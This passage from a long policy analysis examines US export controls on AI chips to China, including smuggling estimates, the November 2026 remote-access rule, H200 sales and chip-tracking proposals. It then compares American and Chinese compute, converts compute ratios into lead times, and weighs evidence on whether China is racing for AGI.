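A country can also protect its lead in compute by slowing its rival's progress. Many plans for an American AI lead therefore combine construction at home with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. American companies or the government build clusters as fast as they can, while the controls slow construction in China. Anthropic's *2028* relies on both. The two policies affect each other because Nvidia's American and Chinese customers compete for chips from the same factories.

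### Why a scarce chip counts twice

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2.

| | United States | China | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| One unit goes to China instead of an American buyer | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| One unit goes to China and American buyers still get all they want | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3.3 |
| The United States builds one more | 11 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
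| China gets one fewer | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

When chips are scarce, a sale to China narrows the gap by twice the amount sold, because the other side loses what China gains. Scarcity matters less for the ratio. Most of the fall, from 5 to 3.3, comes from China's extra unit and would happen even if chips were plentiful.

The last two rows show why denial appeals to a country that is well ahead. Keeping one unit from China doubles the ratio to 10, while the United States would have to build ten more units to reach that ratio through construction alone.

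The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (November 2026) disclosed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. If these were all Nvidia H200s, each would count as about one H100-equivalent, since the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. American companies will have about 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Parrack estimates a nine-to-one American advantage, which would give China about 6 million.

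Delivering the approved chips would cut the ratio from 9 to about 7.8, and delivering all 3.4 million would cut it to between 5.4 and 5.8. The United States would need another 8 to 9 million H100-equivalents to restore the ratio to 9 after the smaller sale. At Colossus 2's prices, these would cost $250 billion to $280 billion, more than the Apollo-sized annual budget that Berg and Ho considered. The government's 25 percent share of the smaller sale would be less than $10 billion, even at $45,000 a chip.

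Chips seem to be scarce. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global Market Intelligence's finding that factories, packaging and memory have struggled to keep up with demand for AI. The H200 is an older design, but TSMC makes it on a process closely related to the one used for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and both use the same type of memory. Making an H200 for a Chinese customer therefore uses capacity that could have produced a Blackwell chip for an American one.

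### Where the supply can be stopped

The United States restricts China's access to compute at several points, and all of them leak.

| Point of control | What the United States restricts | Main leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Sales of advanced AI chips | Smuggling through other countries, and weaker chips designed to fit the limits |
| Contract manufacturing | Foreign factories making AI chips for Chinese designers | Front companies that place the orders |
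| High-bandwidth memory | Sales of the memory on its own | Stockpiles, and memory already attached to a permitted chip |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines for making advanced chips | Older machines, spare parts, and allied suppliers under looser rules |
| Remote access | Large rentals of chips in other countries | Small rentals, front companies, and data centres in the United States |

Controls on chipmaking tools work slowly but affect every chip a country might make later. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands has never let it ship them to China. Chinese factories can use older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. They can also keep using machines they bought before the controls, as long as they can get parts and repairs.

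High-bandwidth memory is a narrower bottleneck because three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all of it. Chinese firms stockpiled it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Selling finished H200 chips to China weakens this control because each one contains 141 gigabytes of the memory that Chinese chip designers find hardest to buy.

In 2024, the contract manufacturer TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another customer were in Huawei's AI chips. Factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The government's latest rule, issued in November 2026, gives factories fewer ways to show this for chips from designers the government has not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

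### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

A newer estimate is much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips if they were all H100s, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if they were all Blackwell chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. Either figure is larger than the number of chips the Commerce Department approved for sale.

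The firm bases the estimate partly on private sources and partly on a comparison of public trade records. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Most of this difference has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China appears only in the Chinese figures.

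The prices are more suspicious. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and their value rose sharply in 2026. That is about what a server with eight advanced AI chips costs, and far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips each, that would be 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips.

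Some of these servers may have been legal, since the trade category also covers ordinary machines, and China was importing some licensed AI chips in the same year. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its estimate, so it has a reason to make the estimate sound important. But the public figures leave out chips that smugglers first bought in the United States, which the firm believes is the largest source of smuggled chips. The total could therefore be well above $11 billion even if part of that trade was legal.

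### Renting instead of smuggling

For years Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries, because the controls applied to the chips rather than to their users. The November 2026 rule is the first broad attempt to close this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule aligns limits on remote access with those on shipping the hardware. In its announcement, the agency unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

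Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Training GPT-4 on 760 H100s would take more than two years.

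Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as one. A company that rented just under the limit at 20 unconnected data centres would have about 15,000 H100s. It could not easily use them for one large training run, but they would be adequate for experiments or serving customers.

The rule also covers chips whose use changes after export. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they can lose access to future American chips.

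Export controls may miss chips rented inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If they do, the compute adds to China's total but is counted in statistics on American construction. The US government could at least cut off these customers' access in a crisis.

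The rule immediately affected the chip trade through Southeast Asia. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters. According to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Asian countries, and some data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. American companies may buy some of them, in which case the export controls will have directly helped construction at home.

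### From the first controls to the H200

American policy towards China tightened for two and a half years and has since changed direction twice.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, which catch the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
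| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume H20 sales |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 to approved customers for a 25 percent payment |
| January 2026 | Formal rule for reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access |

The first rule applied to chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but calculated just as quickly. The 2023 rule stopped relying on connection speed, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed.

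That figure understates the H20's usefulness. To write each word, a model has to read its weights from memory, and the H20 reads from memory slightly faster than the H100. It is therefore a good chip for running finished models, though a poor one for training. A country also needs to run finished models to operate large numbers of AI systems as researchers.

Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

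The H200 decision was a bigger change because that chip calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20. ABC News traces the decision to a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in October 2025. Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200, but not its Blackwell chips, to approved customers. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

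The January rule was meant to protect American buyers. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but a company with a long waiting list can always say that its American orders are on schedule. The rule also capped sales of each product to China at half the volume sold in the United States, which still could have given China one of every three H200s sold in the two countries.

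### Who kept the H200 out

Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that deliveries of licensed chips to China remained negligible, although the number of approved buyers was growing. China began to admit some chips in August, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

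By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared American controls. If Beijing let them in, China's compute would grow by about a tenth.

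Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 to $45,000 each, that is only 53,000 to 80,000 chips, so the Hong Kong figure is either too high or mostly consists of chips that Nvidia did not count as sales in that quarter. On 17 November the company said it had stopped the shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume.

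### The rule in December 2026

In early December 2026 the position is as follows:

- The government does not allow sales of Blackwell chips to China.
- It reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, although Nvidia is no longer shipping them.
- Exporters need a licence for chips that will provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of remote compute.
- Memory and chipmaking tools remain under the earlier controls.
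- The Biden administration's limits on other countries, including its control on exporting model weights, are formally gone.

Congress may soon change the first two. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His approval was the last the bills needed to join the package (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal, 2026).

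The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have addressed scarcity directly by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December, the month Trump approved H200 sales. Nvidia had objected that it never deprives American customers to serve others, but if that is true, the bill would have cost the company little.

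### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act would require some way to tell whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options.

The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved to China could not reply in time to a server in Kuala Lumpur, which is more than 1,500 kilometres from China. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

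The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

The wording of the Chip Security Act may be a bigger problem than the technology. Laiba Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticises a March 2026 version in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" inspections instead of location signals, so an owner who knew the date could bring smuggled chips back for the day. It would also give the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

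That version covers only exported chips, so chips sold to American buyers could lack the mechanism unless manufacturers put it in every chip. If Nanos and colleagues are right that the United States is the largest source of smuggled chips, this gap could matter as much as the choice of inspection method. The bill also would not affect chips already in China.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November and returned within weeks, has long opposed the controls. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Supporters of sales make three main arguments:

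1. Chinese customers help to pay for the research behind the next generation of American chips.
2. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips also write for its software, and switching later is expensive.
3. Every chip that Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei does not, which leaves Huawei with less money and experience.

The third also worries investors. In *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls may help Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, in a way that subsidies never could, and that Nvidia's strongest advantage could be the first thing it loses.

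The argument about research money depends on chips being plentiful. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell a chip withheld from a Chinese company to someone else and lose little or no revenue. If it has chips to spare, Chinese sales bring in extra money and take nothing from American buyers. Supporters of sales cannot consistently use a shortage to predict high profits while denying that Chinese orders compete with American ones.

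The argument about Huawei depends on what limits its growth. A company that could make more chips but lacks customers will shrink if Nvidia takes its sales. But Huawei is limited mainly by a shortage of factories and memory, and Chinese production of AI chips is still small. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, imported chips add to China's compute without displacing any of its own. This reply to the argument is weaker over ten years than over two, because a reliable supply from Nvidia could discourage investment in new Chinese factories.

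While chips are scarce, selling them to China would shrink the American lead even if each chip sold displaced one made in China. In the example of 10 units against 2, if China buys one American unit and makes one fewer itself, it still has 2, but the United States has 9, and the ratio falls from 5 to 4.5. Any benefit would have to come later, through slower growth in China's chip industry. That benefit deserves little weight for someone who expects AGI in 2028, but serious consideration if the race is expected to last into the late 2030s.

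Events have weakened the software argument most. China's government has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, even while Chinese companies are short of compute. Selling chips cannot keep a country dependent if its government won't let them in. But the restrictions also suggest that Beijing agrees with Huang that American chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

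### A plan that needs denial under a government that sells

The paired strategy survived the H200 decision mainly because Beijing turned down most of the chips. Beijing's refusal is a poor basis for a national project. If China's leaders decide to race for superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects, they will presumably lift their restrictions and accept every chip they can get, just when the United States most needs those restrictions in place.

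The approved sales would have weakened the strategy without ruining it. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If the chips reached Chinese laboratories in proportion to what they already have, delivering all 879,000 would cut a leading American laboratory's speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.7, and delivering the full 3.4 million would cut it to about 1.5. A government could make up for the smaller loss with a great deal of construction, but this would cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, and the sales would have earned it less than $10 billion.

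Policy changes also cause problems in themselves. A company planning a large cluster has to guess chip supplies two years ahead, but the rules for China loosened from July 2025 and tightened again in November 2026. Smugglers and Chinese buyers can stockpile chips each time the rules loosen, and later controls do not recover those chips.

Chip export controls can also interfere with construction at home, because China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment, and suspended them after Trump and Xi met. American clusters also depend on Chinese electrical and optical parts. A president who relaxes chip controls to keep those parts coming may be protecting construction at the expense of limiting China's access to chips.

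A national project could itself keep some chips from China. If the government used the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia fill its orders first, and bought on the scale that Berg and Ho considered, Nvidia would have few chips left to sell to China. This would not stop smuggling or rentals, and other American buyers and allies would also get fewer chips.

A law would be harder to reverse than a licensing policy, which a president can change within a day. But if Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act in December 2026 with a ban of only 18 months, the ban will expire in June 2028, several months before a very large cluster begun now would probably open.

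## Whether the United States can stay ahead of China in compute

Clusters, security and export controls are all means to a lead, and plans for a national project make four assumptions about that lead:

1. China is racing to build AGI, or soon will be.
2. The country with more compute will win.
3. The United States can build compute faster than China can.
4. American methods will stay secret.

Aschenbrenner himself doubted the last two. In 2024 he warned that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought electricity would limit the largest clusters more than chips would. China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so he thought a 100 GW cluster would be easier to build there. Chinese factories could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for the A100, the predecessor of the H100,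 and he thought that was good enough. Huawei's chips seemed to cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and China could pay the difference.

Yet he also counted on a "healthy lead" for the United States. The essay is consistent only because he expected that lead to come from better American algorithms, which he thought would be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. On this account, the United States keeps level with China by building clusters and gets ahead by keeping its algorithms secret. Judging by the evidence since then, the American advantage in compute is much larger than he feared, and the advantage in methods looks much smaller than he hoped.

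### How much compute each country has

Estimates of the two countries' shares of the world's AI compute differ mainly in what they count:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75 percent | 15 percent | 5 |
| Where AI chips have gone since 2022 | 72 percent | About 10 percent | 7 |
| Who owned AI chips at the end of 2025 | Over 70 percent (five companies) | Just over 5 percent | 14 |

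The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the second from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the third from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or a tenth of the world's, which matches the second row. None of the estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad in China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound because the data are opaque.

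China's total compute has probably about doubled in 2026. Huawei should add 880,000 H100-equivalents, smugglers perhaps a similar number, and other Chinese chipmakers somewhat less. That would give China about 4 million at the end of the year, while American companies would have about 55 million, or 14 times as many. Parrack's ratio of nine would give China 6 million. Nobody knows enough about smuggling to choose between the two estimates, so 9 to 14 is a reasonable range.

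### Were 7-nanometre chips enough?

Aschenbrenner was nearly right about the quality of China's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. The two may be equal in memory speed per dollar. But he also called the number of chips China could make a critical open question, and so far China has made few.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
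|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

China's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wondered why the United States did not control its export, and six months later it did. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half the chips will use a slower kind, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year.

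Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

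Counting H100-equivalents somewhat understates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because it ignores memory speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's instead of 1 percent.

Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan is right, Chinese engineers can solve the software problems. But 50,000 chips with the average computing power of Huawei's equal about 30,000 H100s, a fiftieth of Colossus 2.

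### Electricity without chips

China has the advantage in power that Aschenbrenner described. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead in energy and the rich democracies well ahead in chips and cloud computing. According to official figures, China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States about 50 GW. More than four-fifths of China's additions were wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their full capacity. Even so, China's electricity use rose by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, equal to a constant 70 GW. At that pace, China adds enough supply for a 100 GW cluster in about 17 months.

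It has not used this advantage to build large AI data centres quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that Huawei has filled with its own chips:

| | Colossus 2, Memphis | Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| From land clearing to first chips running | 8 months | 20 months |
| H100-equivalents in late 2026 | 1.475 million | 81,000 |
| Computing power needed per H100-equivalent | 0.85 kilowatts | 2.1 kilowatts |
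| Cost per H100-equivalent | $32,000 | $79,000 |

The difference in efficiency is likely to grow. Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, should need about 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's planned site in New Mexico should need a third of a kilowatt. At those rates, it would take more than 100 GW in Inner Mongolia to match the computing power of 10 GW in New Mexico. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW Chinese cluster is plausible as a construction project, but it would hold about 27 million H100-equivalents instead of the 100 million he had in mind, and Huawei would need many years to make them.

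American companies also invest four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, according to a contributor to the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. They have more income to invest, too. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The Chinese state could make up for this with public money, but it can't buy memory and chipmaking tools that nobody will sell it.

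The same contributor thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while America runs short of power. This scenario is the strongest argument for Aschenbrenner's original worry. Suppose American companies could connect only 24 GW of new data centres a year, the amount now due in 2027. At the New Mexico site's efficiency, after allowing for cooling, that would power about 50 million new H100-equivalents. An optimistic estimate of Huawei's 2030 output is 12 to 18 million, and other Chinese companies would add to it. The United States would still add more compute than China, but the ratio would have fallen to perhaps two or three to one. Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

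A war over Taiwan would interrupt American chip supplies sooner, but it might not help China catch up. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### From a ratio to a lead in time

To convert an advantage in compute into time, suppose that the leader has *R* times as much as the follower, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when *gᵗ* = *R*. Therefore:

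lead in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute is 1.7 years behind. But the follower's algorithms improve as well. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Combined with the growth in compute, this increases effective compute roughly twelvefold a year and shortens the follower's lag to 0.9 years.

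| American advantage | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Effective compute grows 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (one leading laboratory against another) | 11 months | 6 months |
| 9 times (Parrack's national ratio) | 19 months | 11 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 14 times | 23 months | 13 months |

The last column is uncertain because the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months. Over that range, a tenfold ratio corresponds to between 9 and 14 months.

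Better algorithms multiply the advantage in compute. If the United States had ten times the compute and algorithms worth another factor of ten, its effective advantage would be a factor of 100 and its lead 22 months. A spy who stole all the algorithms would cut that lead to 11 months. A rival that learned some of them by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) might reduce the algorithmic advantage from a factor of ten to three, which would leave a lead of 16 months. If a rival stole a model's weights, the United States would immediately lose its lead in that model, although it could still run ten times as many copies.

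If, as Aschenbrenner assumes, the two countries had equal clusters and American methods were worth a factor of 10 to 100 in compute, the United States would lead by 11 to 22 months, and it could lose that entire lead if the methods were stolen. Its present advantage in hardware is safer from theft because a spy can't copy 50 million chips.

The American lead is also very expensive to extend. Each doubling of the ratio of American to Chinese compute adds just over three months to the lead at twelvefold annual growth. Doubling the 55 million H100-equivalents that American companies will have at the end of 2026 would cost about $1.8 trillion at Colossus 2's prices. Even after spending that much, the lead from compute alone would be far short of Aschenbrenner's two years.

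The formula has several limits. It uses the follower's growth rate, and China's stock of chips seems to be doubling each year instead of quadrupling. With the same improvement in algorithms, a tenfold advantage in compute would give a lead of about 16 months. The formula also treats each country as one developer, but American compute is divided among competing companies. If AI systems took over research and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, a tenfold advantage would last only six months, though much more would happen in that time.

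Compute also lets a country run more copies of a finished model, so a compute advantage that gives less than a year's lead in training could still be decisive in research or war. But if the contest is for customers, a cheap model may be good enough. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States, which has bet on the most advanced models, could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

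### The gap between the models

Since 2023, according to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has been as short as four months and as long as 14. Government tests in 2026 gave similar results:

| Tester | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
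| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute. UK AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so China was catching up in hacking by mid-2026.

Gaps stated as percentages have varied much more. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent difference between the best models in Stanford's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October. But by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1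 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 28 percent.

Part of this change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October, when it added harder tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Qi's *美国大模型为何再度领先* (2026) points out that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it measures whether a model can do long and difficult work.

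Results for GLM-5.2 support him. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 98.6 percent on a public set of mathematics problems, against 99.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private programming test, it scored 41.7 percent, against 80.1 percent for Mythos Preview. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both get nearly everything right, and developers can also train for public tests. Results for Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company as K3.1 Pro, were similarly split in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it matched or beat leading American models in users' ratings. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest American models in hacking.

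The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain such uneven results, because a model trained on another's answers may copy common skills better than rare ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. American companies are now trying to stop this extraction, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

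Measuring the gap in months is also difficult, because companies release models at intervals and a Chinese model usually falls between two American ones in capability. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a trend line. These methods can give different results. Epoch AI finds that in 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. But it also finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

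A gap of four to eight months is close to the six months that the formula gives between two leading laboratories when the Americans have no advantage in methods. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Chinese laboratories have copied whatever better methods the Americans had, or matched them with their own. The fourth assumption has therefore mostly failed already, although no theft of weights has been proven. However, these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory's best unreleased model may be months ahead of them.

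### Is China racing for AGI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that the United States should race.

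Lovely pointed instead to China's national AI plan of 2017, which aims for world leadership by 2030 and an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. He read this as ordinary industrial policy. He also found mistakes that made him doubt the Commission's expertise, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The episode reminded him of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but it turned out that the Soviets had four and the United States had dozens.

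One reader objected that a plan from 2017 reveals little about what China's leaders believed after ChatGPT. Lovely agreed that it was not the best guide to their intentions, but thought it telling that the Commission had nothing better to support such a serious proposal. He is right that the Commission had to make its case and didn't. But its report hardly discussed whether China was racing, so it is poor evidence that China wasn't.

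There was, however, some evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or the general-purpose AI that already existed. The heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have named AGI as their goal.

Later Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes a state programme called East Data, West Compute, which aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops (300 quintillion operations a second) in 2025. By 2023 the country had 633 large data centres, rather than a single giant cluster for AGI. Goujon and colleagues describe a "full-stack vision for AI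 diffusion", meaning that China wants to spread its whole range of AI products. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that China gives away model weights to make other countries dependent on it. But even that is a strategy for winning users, and a government secretly racing to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best models.

China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is the most telling evidence of how soon it expects AGI. Beijing has reportedly kept 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, equivalent to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Beijing expected AGI by then, it would want every one of them. Instead, it seems to be protecting its own chipmakers, as a government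 planning for the 2030s might.

China could still enter a race. Aschenbrenner compared it to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but became a strong rival within a year and a half of taking the threat seriously. If Beijing pooled the 4 million H100-equivalents China probably has into one project, that project would have more than twice as much compute as OpenAI used in December 2025. For now, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments are both expressing concern about AI's risks.

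### Signs that the lead is growing or closing

| Measurement | Late 2026 | The lead is growing if | The lead is closing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| American compute divided by Chinese compute | 9 to 14 | The ratio rises | China's stock grows by a larger factor each year than America's |
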